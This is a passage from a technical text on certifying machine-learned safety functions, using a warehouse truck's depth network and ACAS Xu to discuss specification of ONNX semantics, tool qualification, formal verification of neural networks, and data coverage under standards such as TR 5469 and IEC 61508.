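To say that the truck's computer calculates the network correctly, engineers need an exact statement of what the network specifies. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, address this problem for aircraft. The authors, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguish four levels of detail:

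- Level 0 gives the mathematical formulas, with ideal real numbers.
- Level 1 adds the number format and the treatment of results outside its range. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so the description has to define the result of 127 + 1.
- Level 2 fixes the order of all elementary operations and the approximations for functions such as the exponential. The order matters because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c).
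- Level 3 assigns the operations to registers and arithmetic units and fixes the rounding. An implementation that matches at this level reproduces the original results bit for bit.

Valot and colleagues conclude that ONNX only roughly meets level 0, because some operator definitions lack critical details. It falls short of level 1 because it does not define what happens to values outside the number range.

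Even a simple operation is not fully specified by its name. For example, a program can use linear interpolation to double a row of two pixels, with values 0 and 10, to four pixels. Aligning the centres of the outermost pixels gives 0, 3.33, 6.67, 10, while aligning the outer edges of the row gives 0, 2.5, 7.5, 10. Both methods are reasonable. ONNX has a setting for this choice, but an exporter and a graph compiler must still interpret it the same way.

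Bit-for-bit agreement is hard to achieve, so Valot and colleagues propose a tolerance instead. As with the truck's margin, the model's error and the computation's error must together stay within the acceptable limit, so the tolerance is the largest acceptable error minus the largest error of the trained network. Other measures of quality require other formulas, and the smallest resulting tolerance applies.

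One test of the method used a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The network's largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, which left a tolerance of 0.44. But the designers also required a coefficient of determination (the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for) of at least 0.83. The network achieved 0.841, which reduced the tolerance to 0.008. C code running on an embedded PowerPC processor deviated from the original network by at most 7 × 10⁻⁷ over 4,288 samples, less than one ten-thousandth of that tolerance. For a second network, which estimates loads on an aircraft, code from the open-source generators onnx2c and ACETONE had the same maximum deviation over 2,000 samples.

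Comparing two implementations on the same inputs is called a back-to-back test. It does not require the true answers, so the truck's developers could use every image their cameras have recorded and add artificial ones with extreme values. They should compare the truck's results with those of the original training framework, as Valot and colleagues did. If they used the exported file as the reference, both sides would contain any mistake the exporter made.

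The helicopter results have limits. The maximum over 4,288 samples is not guaranteed to hold for other inputs, and Valot and colleagues suggest that future work should prove the bound. They also switched off compiler optimisation, which makes agreement easier. Neither onnx2c nor ACETONE supported the recurrent operator in the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a development tool for safety-critical software, and generated the code from there.

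### A safety profile for ONNX

Safe ONNX (SONNX), a working group within the ONNX community, is trying to make the ONNX specification exact. *Dependable AI*, an announcement by member Critical Software, lists Airbus, Thales and ONERA among the other members. The group is developing a safety profile that restricts the operators and defines their behaviour precisely. Jenn presented initial results in *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference.

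ONNX has many operators to define. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a system for verifying machine learning programs, counts 193. CAISAR's developers supported only a subset and had to write down what these operators mean. In the early years, tests could not replace definitions, since *Sionnx* (2019) found only a few handwritten conformance tests for each operator.

SONNX members describe each operator in words, formulas and examples. For some operators, they also translate the description into a formal definition in Why3, a tool for proving programs correct. They then write a program that performs the operation step by step, prove that it satisfies the definition, and extract C code from it. The proof applies to the Why3 program, so developers still have to trust the extraction and the C compiler. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which accompanies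 a 2026 conference paper, contains these specifications and the code. Its example network is a logistic regression, a weighted sum followed by a single non-linear function, which is tiny compared with a depth network.

In separate work, the group defines how operators combine into a graph. The general definition allows execution to proceed in more than one way, and the proof shows that a concrete implementation is deterministic and correct. Critical Software expects the verified code to serve as a trusted reference for back-to-back tests of faster implementations, a role that doesn't require it to be fast.

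### Trusting the tools

An exporter does not run on the truck, but it can introduce errors into the software that does. IEC 61508 sorts such offline tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that contributes to the executable program. A T2 tool supports testing or checking, so a fault in it can hide a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes directly or indirectly to the executable. Developers need evidence, such as test results or a record of successful use, that a T3 tool conforms to its specification. Without this evidence, they have to control the faults that the tool might introduce.

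Exporters, graph compilers and code generators belong in class T3. Annex A of TR 5469 notes that certified tools of this kind are hard to find, because developers typically use off-the-shelf software. The annex treats training tools differently from inference tools. On a literal reading, a training framework is also T3, because its weights end up in the truck. But evidence that the framework conforms to its specification would only show that it carried out the training steps correctly. The weights could still be bad, so developers need separate evidence about them.

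According to Valot and colleagues, it is unclear whether a converted network is equivalent to the original unless developers use a converter that is qualified or has enough service experience, or review both versions. People cannot review millions of weights by eye, but a program can compare them, and a back-to-back test can compare the outputs. These checking programs would be T2 tools. NVIDIA's TensorRT package for vehicle computers includes a builder, which converts a network into an executable form, and a separate consistency checker.

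### Results that arrive too late

A correct depth image must also arrive in time to prevent a collision. At 2 m/s, a delay of 50 milliseconds lets the truck travel another 0.10 m, which is the entire margin for errors in the earlier example. Engineers therefore look for the worst-case execution time, the longest a calculation can take for any input. Annex A lists this analysis as applicable to AI.

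The number of steps in a feed-forward network is easy to bound because it doesn't depend on what the image shows. A 3 × 3 filter that produces an output at every pixel of a 640 × 480 image needs 9 × 307,200 = 2,764,800 multiplications, whether the aisle is empty or full of people. In conventional software, the number of steps often depends on the scene, for instance when a program examines each detected object in turn. The truck's ordinary code for finding obstacles in the depth image may therefore be harder to bound than the network.

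Running time can vary even when the number of operations is fixed, because a processor may have to wait for data while other programs use the same memory. On a simple processor, engineers can often calculate an upper limit on the running time from the instructions. On a graphics processor (GPU), they may have to rely on measurements with a safety margin, and the longest measured time may not be the longest possible. A timer can limit the consequences by stopping the truck if no depth image arrives before the deadline, so that a late result causes an unnecessary stop rather than a failure to stop.

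### What the certificates cover

Annex A describes TensorRT as certified but does not name the standard or the version. It probably refers to the German testing company TÜV SÜD's certification of DRIVE OS 5.2, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. Burke reports in *Safe Travels* that this system met ASIL B of ISO 26262, which grades automotive safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* (2023) lists TensorRT and the CUDA libraries as parts of the certified system.

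For later products, the wording of the announcements shows whether a certificate had been issued. In January 2025, NVIDIA announced that DriveOS 6.0 conformed to ASIL D "upon certification release", so it had not yet been certified. By June 2026, according to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026*, TÜV SÜD had inspected NVIDIA's Thor chip and certified Halos Core, a part of its safety software, under ISO 26262. TÜV Rheinland, another testing company, was still inspecting IGX Thor, a computer based on this chip, for certification readiness. This inspection matters more for a warehouse truck than the automotive certificate does, because IGX Thor is designed for robots and industrial machines.

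NVIDIA's claims for IGX also differ by type of failure. In its product brief, NVIDIA describes the development processes for the chip and for Halos Core as compliant with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D and "compatible" with IEC 61508 up to SIL 3. For random hardware failures, it claims only ASIL B and SIL 2, except for the Safety Island, a separate section of the chip with its own power supply, for which it claims SIL 3. The Safety Island has far less computing power than the GPU, so a large depth network would presumably run on the GPU, under the SIL 2 claim. That would match the SIL 2 assumed earlier for the protective stop, but a SIL 3 function would need further measures, such as a second channel.

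NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, but its reports are not certificates. The American accreditation body ANAB (2025) accredits the laboratory to review hardware documentation against NVIDIA's own safety requirements, which draw on ISO 26262. NVIDIA (2026) says the laboratory helps partners prepare for certification by third parties.

The safety version of TensorRT also supports less than the standard version. In the notes for an earlier release, NVIDIA listed matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in neural networks, as a planned addition. According to NVIDIA's 2026 notes, the safety package for the QNX operating system excludes a group of precompiled GPU routines. Developers who want to rely on a certificate have to check that it covers their TensorRT version, operating system and every operator in their network. They also have to follow the conditions in the safety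 manual and are themselves responsible for the network's weights.

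## Models that engineers can review or prove correct

Engineers also need evidence about the model. If people wrote its parameters, or can analyse them after training, much of that evidence is the kind engineers already produced for the data that adapt a standard product to a particular site, long before anyone proposed neural networks for safety functions.

### Safety data before machine learning

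A laser scanner that protects a robot cell comes from the factory with no information about the cell. The engineer who installs it enters the zones where it must stop the robot, and a wrong zone can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code. In IEC 61508, "software" therefore covers data as well as programs, as Analog Devices' *Functional Safety of Data Configured Devices* points out.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 includes an informative Annex G on data-driven systems. The basic functions of these systems follow IEC 61508, and data then adapt each system to a specific application. The annex sorts the systems into six classes, G2 to G7, by how much users can configure and how powerful the means of configuration are. In G2, a few parameters select among built-in behaviours. In G7, the most demanding class, users configure the system in what is effectively an ordinary programming language.

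According to Analog Devices, engineers working with G2 specify each data item, verify that the running system contains the right data, validate all combinations of the data and prevent later changes. For G3, where the data can describe much more, they also check that the data are consistent and follow rules, and validate that the data match reality, for instance that a track plan shows the actual track. Typical faults include a wrong unit, a setting for a feature that the device lacks, and an obstacle missing from an air traffic database. The missing obstacle is the hardest to find, because every entry that is present may be correct.

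Engineers can realistically validate all combinations only for small sets of data. An automatic test can check all 1,024 combinations of ten on-off settings. A million weights would have too many combinations to test, even if each weight had only two possible values.

A larger example is the railway interlocking, which prevents signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. Its program can be the same at every station, while data describe the local signals, points and platforms. Techniques de l'Ingénieur also counts train characteristics such as mass, length and braking among the data of railway systems. *EN 50128:2011*, from the European standards body CENELEC, covers the generic software in clause 7 and its configuration, which could consist of "data, algorithms, or both", in clause 8. Its successor, *EN 50716:2023*, removes algorithms from the definition of configuration, so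 anyone who configures a system with additional programs now has to develop them under the same requirements as other software.

EN 50716 requires a strict separation between program and data, so that engineers can update either one without changing the other unless the interface between them changes. Before they install a revised program, they must establish that the old data still fit it, or revise the data. Functional tests of the data are mandatory at every level, and at SIL 3 and 4 CENELEC highly recommends a formal proof that the data are correct. For an interlocking, such a proof might show that the data never allow two routes at the same time if they share a set of points.

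Aviation has a similar concept, the parameter data item. DO-178C (2011), the software guidance of the American aviation body RTCA, defines it as a separately managed set of data that influences a program's behaviour without changing its executable code. Developers may verify the data separately from the program only if tests have shown that the program handles every permitted data file correctly and withstands faulty ones, and if they can verify all behaviour that results from the data. Otherwise, they must verify program and data together.

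For cars, Annex C of ISO 26262-6 distinguishes configuration data, which control how developers build the software, from calibration data, such as an engine's idle speed, which they add after the build. Developers specify the purpose, valid values, units and known dependencies of both. They also need a way, such as a checksum, to detect unintended changes to safety-related calibration data.

### Meaning, range and requirement

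Separate checks are possible for much the same reason in all these standards: each value has a meaning, a permitted range and a requirement that it serves. EN 50716 mentions a door controller with an adjustable warning sound. Suppose the value is the number of seconds the sound lasts before the doors close. The permitted range might be 2 to 10 seconds, and the requirement might be that passengers have time to clear the doorway. A reviewer who finds the value 0.3 knows it is wrong without reading the program. Testers can show that the program works with every value from 2 to 10 and rejects all others, without knowing which value a railway will choose.

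A weight in a neural network usually has none of the three. Suppose a unit multiplies a positive input by 0.5 and the next layer multiplies the result by 3.0. The input then contributes with a factor of 1.5, as it would with weights of 5.0 and 0.3. If the unit outputs zero for negative sums, as is common, developers can rescale its weights in this way without changing any output of the network, provided they rescale its offset too. No range for a single weight can therefore separate good networks from bad ones. Developers can also swap two units in a layer, together with their connections, and get a different list of weights for the same function. A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ such orderings, so the weight in a given position means nothing by itself.

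Requirements also apply to the network as a whole, not to particular weights. If developers train a network twice from different random starting values, they typically get two different sets of weights that perform about equally well. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) observes in its guidance on data that many standards treat data much like software, although the two are obviously different. Learned weights fit neither category well, because people can't review them line by line like a program or value by value like a door controller's settings.

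EN 50716 also marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" in the software architecture at SIL 1 to 4, so a railway supplier who uses them has to justify the choice in writing. This applies even if the supplier declares the weights application data and the inference software generic, which would satisfy the demand for rigid separation. CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment of April 2026, leaves the rating unchanged. It treats building a model with undetermined parameters, and programming the algorithm that trains it, as conventional software engineering. According to the draft, however, people can't analyse the structure of the trained result, so they don't know how much of it their tests cover, and they can't use static analysis instead.

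The same draft says that the table with this rating does not directly apply to the production of application data, so developers could use machine learning to read track plans and propose data for an interlocking. EN 50716 allows them to verify the tool that produces the data instead of the data itself, but with a learned tool they would again have to verify a learned model. Checking the proposed data is much easier, because every entry refers to something an inspector can visit.

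Not all AI has this problem. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) considers symbolic AI software, such as expert systems, mostly amenable to standard verification and validation, unlike machine-learned software. In an expert system, a rule that limits a truck to 0.5 m/s on a wet floor has a meaning, a range and a requirement, like the door setting.

Parameters also have to stay fixed long enough for engineers to review them. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter whose neural network adjusted the flight controls, partly to compensate for damaged control surfaces. Some adaptive controllers in this line of research kept learning during flight, which conflicts with Annex G's rule against changes after configuration. Ladkin uses the aircraft to argue that TR 5469's description of AI does not fit adaptive control, because the network issues commands rather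 than predictions. His objection is narrow because the text he quotes gives prediction only as an example. That text also confirms that a version of what is now clause 8.1.2 used "algorithm" for the part that computes.

### From a table of scores to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows that a model can lose its readable parameters and still allow proofs. It is part of the ACAS X family, developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, ACAS Xu gives one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

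Its designers did not write a rule for every encounter. They described how aircraft move, assigned costs to events such as a near collision or an unnecessary turn, and had a computer calculate the expected cost of each advisory in each situation. In simplified form, the score of advisory a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum covers all possible next situations, and the minimum assumes that the system will choose the best advisory a′ from then on. For example, suppose a near collision has a cost of 1 and a turn has a cost of 0.01. If flying straight on has a 5% probability of leading to a near collision, its score is 0.05. If a turn reduces the probability to 0.5%, its score is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, and the system advises the turn because its score is lower.

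The result is a large table of scores. Nobody could review every entry, but each has a meaning, and an engineer can recalculate any of them from the costs and the description of flight. Reviewers can concentrate on these inputs, which are far fewer, and on the program that calculates the table.

The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Developers later replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft), six hidden layers of 50 units, and five outputs, one score per advisory.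 That makes 13,305 parameters per network and about 600,000 in total, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

Engineers cannot interpret the weights that the compression produced, but the inputs and outputs kept their physical meaning. An engineer can still write "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, do not advise clear of conflict" as a condition on the five input numbers and five output scores.

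### Proof by cases

To prove such a condition, a program has to cover infinitely many inputs. This is possible because many networks consist of straight pieces. A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the truck's distance rule contained one such unit:

distance = 5.0 − 0.008 × row − 0.004 × max(0, row − 200)

The task is to prove that the distance is at most 3.5 m for every row from 190 to 479. From row 190 to row 200, the unit outputs 0, and the distance is greatest at row 190, at 3.48 m. Beyond row 200, the formula becomes 5.8 − 0.012 × row, which stays below 3.4 m. These two calculations cover the whole range, including fractions of a row that no test would include.

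Each further unit can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. The program searches for an input that violates the desired property, at first ignoring that each unit's output has to match its sum. It then repairs mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. A solution with no mismatches is a counterexample, and if the program can rule out all solutions, the property holds.

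They tested ten properties. The times below are totals over the networks for which the program reached a result.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, no result for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | Proved for 1 of 36 networks, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
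| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: clear of conflict is not the best advisory | Proved for all 42 tested | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: clear of conflict is not the best advisory | Proved for all 42 tested | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
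| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | No result for 1 network | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left again | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 network | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 hours |

Verification also found a violation in 35 networks, where the advisory to carry on could receive the worst of the five scores even though the intruder was far away and slow. The designers would not have wanted this, although it is more likely to cause an unnecessary turn than a collision. Earlier evidence for the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out such an input. Engineers still have to find the cause of a counterexample. The network may approximate the table badly, the table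 may contain the same behaviour, or the person who wrote the property may have overlooked a legitimate exception.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verification has become much faster since 2017. Developers of verification tools have competed every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The 2025 competition had eight teams and used 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems, with the tools running on cloud computers of equal cost. The organisers scheduled the seventh competition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

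ACAS Xu remains one of the standard problem sets. It has 186 combinations of a network and a property, and the best tools decide all of them within the time limit of about two minutes each. In 2017, a single proof of property 6 took 50 hours.

The competition's networks have also grown. One problem set, introduced in 2022, uses the image classifier VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the tools only have to show that the classification of one given image stays the same if some or all of its 150,528 values change slightly. For small changes, most units stay on the same side of zero, so the tools have to split few cases. A network's size is therefore a poor measure of what someone has proved about it. Proving a property of a small network for all distances from 0 to 10 km can be harder than proving that tiny changes to one image don't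 affect a large network's classification.

Tools also differ in their guarantees. A complete method finds an answer for every problem given enough time, whereas an incomplete one may return no answer. Most incomplete methods are still sound, meaning they never report a false property as true. In the 2022 competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other did not, so developers who get no answer from one tool should try another.

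The tools have bugs too, and the competition's organisers deduct points for wrong answers. Under IEC 61508, a verifier would be a T2 tool, like the programs used for back-to-back tests. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also fail to hold on a real computer, which rounds numbers.

### The properties nobody wrote down

The ACAS Xu results suggest that such proofs do not put a network on the same footing as reviewed data. Property 3 applies only to distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an intruder within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading and high speeds for both aircraft. This region covers 0.5% of the full range of distances, 1.9% of the directions, 0.7% of the headings and 20% of each aircraft's speeds. Multiplied together, these shares come to about one 40-millionth of the input space. Head-on encounters deserve far more attention than this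 share suggests, because volume does not measure risk, but the proof of property 3 does not cover the rest of the space.

A review of a door controller's data covers every value, whereas proving ten properties of a network covers only ten aspects of its behaviour. People choose those properties based on what they already think might go wrong, so if nobody thinks of an intruder that overtakes from behind, no property covers it.

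ACAS Xu has a way around this, because the original table specifies a score for every situation it contains. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) verified networks against the table and kept parts of the table as a fallback for regions where the comparison failed. With such a reference, verifiers can in principle cover the whole input space. But the reference exists only because someone had already solved the problem without a neural network, and the network merely saves memory.

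The truck's depth network has no such reference. It must never overestimate the distance to a person by more than a stated amount. To prove that it never does, engineers would need a mathematical description of all images that show a person, and such a description might make the network unnecessary. But they can specify a property for a single image, for example that the estimate changes by at most 0.1 m if every pixel changes by at most one brightness step. Proving this rules out sudden jumps caused by slight noise, but does not show that the estimate is right. If the network places a crouching worker at eight metres instead of two, the proof guarantees only that the estimate stays between 7.9 and 8.1 metres under slight noise.

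A correct decision can also be part of a bad sequence, such as a left turn followed by a right turn that cancels it. Some researchers therefore verify the whole control loop, in which each output changes the next input. Researchers compared four tools in a 2026 competition for such problems. These methods suit controllers with a few physical inputs better than networks that process camera images, because someone has to model how the inputs change, which is much easier for a distance than for an image.

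### Extracting knowledge into ordinary software

Engineers can use a network to learn about their application and then write conventional software, instead of proving something about the network itself. Clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469 describes this indirect route.

Suppose developers train a network on brake tests so that it predicts a truck's stopping distance from its speed. It predicts 0.15 m at 0.5 m/s, 0.40 m at 1 m/s and 1.20 m at 2 m/s. An engineer recognises a textbook formula:

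stopping distance = 0.2 × speed + speed² / (2 × 2.5)

The first number is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and the second a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². Because both numbers now have a meaning, the engineer can compare them with the data sheets of the controller and the brakes, set a permitted range for each, and name the requirement they help meet. The truck runs the formula instead of the network.

At 3 m/s, the formula gives 2.40 m, but the network predicts only 2.10 m. The network may have extrapolated badly because there were few tests at that speed, or the brakes may behave differently at high speed. The engineer has to measure to find out. If the formula were made to match the network at this point, it could leave the truck 0.30 m short of the distance it needs to stop, and people might trust the error more because it came from an equation.

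Extraction can be automatic. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained networks to play simple games and to balance a pole on a cart, then trained decision trees to imitate the networks. The trees performed as well as the networks, and the researchers could prove that one of them never loses a toy version of the video game Pong. The trees' inputs were quantities such as the position and speed of a ball. A tree that works directly on pixels would test, for example, whether pixel 48,210 is brighter than 93. A reviewer could easily read that test but would learn nothing from it.

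The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 also notes that decision trees in real applications quickly become too complex to understand, and it refers to methods of simplifying them for expert review. Simplification may reduce accuracy, so engineers then have to show that the tree performs adequately on data from the application. Its resemblance to the network is not evidence of safety.

### Explanations of a network that stays in service

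Reviewing the tree is less informative if the tree only explains the network and the network still controls the truck. Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 98% of 500,000 test images. If the tree replaces the network, the 10,000 disagreements are harmless wherever the tree is right. If the network stays in control, reviewing the tree doesn't show what the truck will do in those 10,000 cases, which may well include the unusual scenes that matter most.

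Other methods mark the parts of an image that influenced a result, usually with a coloured overlay. Such overlays can look convincing without depending much on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared overlays before and after replacing trained weights with random ones. The overlays from some methods changed a great deal, as they should, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. An overlay that outlines a person equally well for a network with random weights may be responding to the edges in the image.

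According to clause 8.3 of TR 5469, a system may give clear and coherent information about its decisions that is nevertheless inaccurate or incomplete. The clause's criteria for an explanation are whether it is correct, complete and reproducible, and whether its recipient can understand it. The clause also notes that limiting the size and complexity of explanations may lead to systems that make worse decisions. It describes explanations as useful for choosing between models and for investigating failures, provided that the system has recorded its inputs.

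Explanations help the truck's developers most in finding faults. If a sound method shows that the estimate for a worker depends mainly on the yellow line beside the worker, the developers have reason to distrust the network in aisles without lines. A finding that the estimate depends on the worker's body applies only to that image, and the network may still rely on the line in others.

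## Learned models that cannot be read: evidence from data and development

Nobody can review the truck's depth network or prove its estimates correct, but its developers know which images they trained it on and how, and they can test it on new ones. Clause 9.3 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes this as an indirect route to evidence. The direct route is to extract understandable knowledge from the trained model, which is generally harder.

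### Data in place of a specification

When developers train a network, they replace most of the written requirements with training data and a loss function, which is the formula for the error that training reduces. Neither contains a sentence such as "do not overestimate the distance to a crouching person by more than 0.06 m".

The choice of loss function alone can determine which network results from training. Suppose a crouching worker fills 1% of an image. Network A is wrong by 0.10 m at every pixel. Network B is exact everywhere except on the worker, whom it places 8 m away instead of 2 m. If the loss function averages the sizes of the errors, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.06, so training favours the network that lets the truck hit the worker. If it averages the squares of the errors, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.36, so training favours A. An average also doesn't show where the errors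 are, so good accuracy is not sufficient evidence of safety.

A reviewer who wants to know how a conventional program handles wet floors can look up the requirement and the code that implements it. In a data set, the answer may be spread across 3,000 of 500,000 images. If the data set has no images of wet floors, the truck is fit only for dry floors, although nobody decided that. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) calls such assumptions implicit and says that training data contain assumptions about the system, while test data contain assumptions about where people may use it.

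According to clause 9.1 of TR 5469, a network cannot learn what is not in the data and will probably learn what is, though not always perfectly. The first claim is slightly too strong, since networks often cope with scenes they have never seen, but it is a sensible basis for planning.

Wrong labels are another common cause of errors. A depth network's labels are measured distances. If the measuring laser sits 5 cm in front of the camera and nobody corrects for this, every label is 5 cm too short. The network learns the error and passes its tests, because the test data contain the same error. Only a check with a different instrument, such as a tape measure, would expose the error.

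### Remedies that interfere with each other

When engineers of conventional software find a risk, they add a measure against it, such as a speed limit on wet floors. They usually design these measures not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. For a neural network, the measure may be additional training images, but all training images affect the same weights.

A rule with a single parameter is enough to show the problem. Suppose a truck estimates distance from a person's height in the image:

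distance in metres = k / height in pixels

A standing person 2 m away is 360 pixels tall in the image, and a crouching person 180. Fitting k to one image of each by least squares gives k = 432, and dividing k by the height gives estimated distances of 1.2 m and 2.4 m. If the truck stops at estimates of 2.5 m or less, it stops for both. However, a person carrying a ladder is 540 pixels tall at 2 m, so the truck stops when that person is still 6 m away.

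To reduce these unnecessary stops, the developers add an image of a person with a ladder, also at 2 m. The best value of k is now about 485. The estimate for the person with the ladder improves slightly, from 0.8 m to 0.9 m. But the estimate for the crouching person rises from 2.4 m to 2.7 m, so the truck no longer stops for someone who crouches 2 m away.

A real network has millions of parameters and may well distinguish the three cases, but nobody can tell from the weights whether it does. Developers therefore must repeat the tests for every hazard after each change to the data. They must also do so after fine-tuning an existing network (continuing its training for a new task). Ullrich and colleagues point out that this changes the weights and makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete.

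### From hazards to attributes

Code coverage provides little information about a network, so developers can instead measure how many kinds of situation their data contain. They first have to decide which situations matter, and TR 5469 links this decision to the hazard and risk analysis.

The truck's developers first limit the operating domain, for instance to level indoor aisles with at least 50 lux of light. Then they take a hazardous event, such as the truck driving towards a person in its path, and ask what might make the network overestimate the distance. A crouching person has an unusual shape, dark clothes give little contrast in dim light, and a pallet may hide half the body. The developers turn each cause into an attribute with a list of possible values and record the values that apply to each image.

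Annex C of TR 5469 draws on a guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It suggests looking for attributes in sources such as published hazard lists, experience with earlier systems, conversations with users and odd cases from early trials. For the most demanding applications, it adds fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

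The network also needs a measurable target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes earlier work that puts such targets into an assume-guarantee contract. For the truck, the contract might guarantee that the network overestimates the distance to a person within 3 m by at most 0.06 m, assuming that the lens is clean and the light is at least 50 lux. The rest of the system must then ensure that both assumptions hold.

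### Four questions about the data

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469 contains four criteria for the data. Put as questions, they are:

1. Do the data contain every hazardous scenario from the hazard and risk analysis?
2. Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations behind each hazard?
3. Are the data for each situation numerous and diverse enough?
4. Do the results stay stable under changes that a person would consider irrelevant?

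The truck's developers check for missing scenarios by counting images. Suppose that of 40,000 images of people, 900 show someone crouching and none show someone lying down. The developers will recognize this as a gap only if their analysis includes a worker who has collapsed in the aisle, so the data can't be more complete than the analysis.

Variations take more work because attributes may matter in combination. The 900 images of crouching people might all come from one bright aisle. The counts for each attribute would then look sufficient, although the network was never trained on an image of someone crouching in dim light. Four attributes with three values each have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Real systems have many more attributes, so collecting data for every combination soon becomes unrealistic.

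Pairwise coverage is a compromise that software testers have long used. It requires every value of each attribute to occur at least once with every value of each other attribute. For the truck, nine kinds of scene are enough:

| Scene | Posture | Light | Clothing | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | Bright | Dark | Full |
| 2 | Standing | Dim | Pale | Half hidden |
| 3 | Standing | From behind | High-visibility | Edge of image |
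| 4 | Crouching | Bright | Pale | Edge of image |
| 5 | Crouching | Dim | High-visibility | Full |
| 6 | Crouching | From behind | Dark | Half hidden |
| 7 | Lying | Bright | High-visibility | Half hidden |
| 8 | Lying | Dim | Dark | Edge of image |
| 9 | Lying | From behind | Pale | Full |

Each of the 54 pairs of values occurs exactly once. But the table contains no crouching person in dark clothes in dim light, which may be the most dangerous scene, although any two of these three conditions occur together. The nine scenes cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples, and covering all of them takes at least 27 scenes. Annex C suggests pairwise coverage for medium requirements and allows stricter coverage, such as triples, for high ones. Developers can also add the combinations that worry them most.

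Each row of the table describes a kind of scene, for which the developers need many images. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 1,000 nearly identical images of one crouching worker in about half a minute, so the number of different people, aisles, cameras and days is more informative than the number of images. Since nobody can list every difference that might matter, TR 5469 relies on control of the collection process, which can include recording in several warehouses and on every shift. Simulated images can supplement real images of scenes that are rare or dangerous to stage. The amount of test data needed depends partly on how much risk reduction the function must provide, and showing that a failure rate is low requires a lot of data.

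To test stability, the developers alter an image and compare the network's estimates before and after. Suppose the network estimates that a worker is 1.40 m away. The estimate changes to 1.43 m when the image is slightly brighter and 1.38 m when it is mirrored. A simulated drop of water on the lens raises it to 2.10 m, which reveals a weakness. This method, called metamorphic testing, doesn't require true distances because it only checks how two results relate. A network that always outputs 1.40 m would pass, so the developers also need tests with known distances.

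Test images also have to be independent of the training images. If developers split the frames of a video at random between training and testing, almost every test image closely resembles a training image, and the network can do well by memorizing. All images of a given person or warehouse should therefore go into the same set. The "validation data" of machine learning don't count as independent, because developers use them to tune the network and decide when to stop training. They also have nothing to do with safety validation. Comparing two networks trained on the same data doesn't solve the problem either, because both may miss collapsed workers if the data contain none.

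### When the warehouse changes

Even data that satisfy all four criteria describe the past, and the inputs in service may differ from those in training. This is called data drift. For example, a technician might replace the truck's camera with a newer version that produces darker images. The people and distances are the same, but the images are now unlike those the network learned from.

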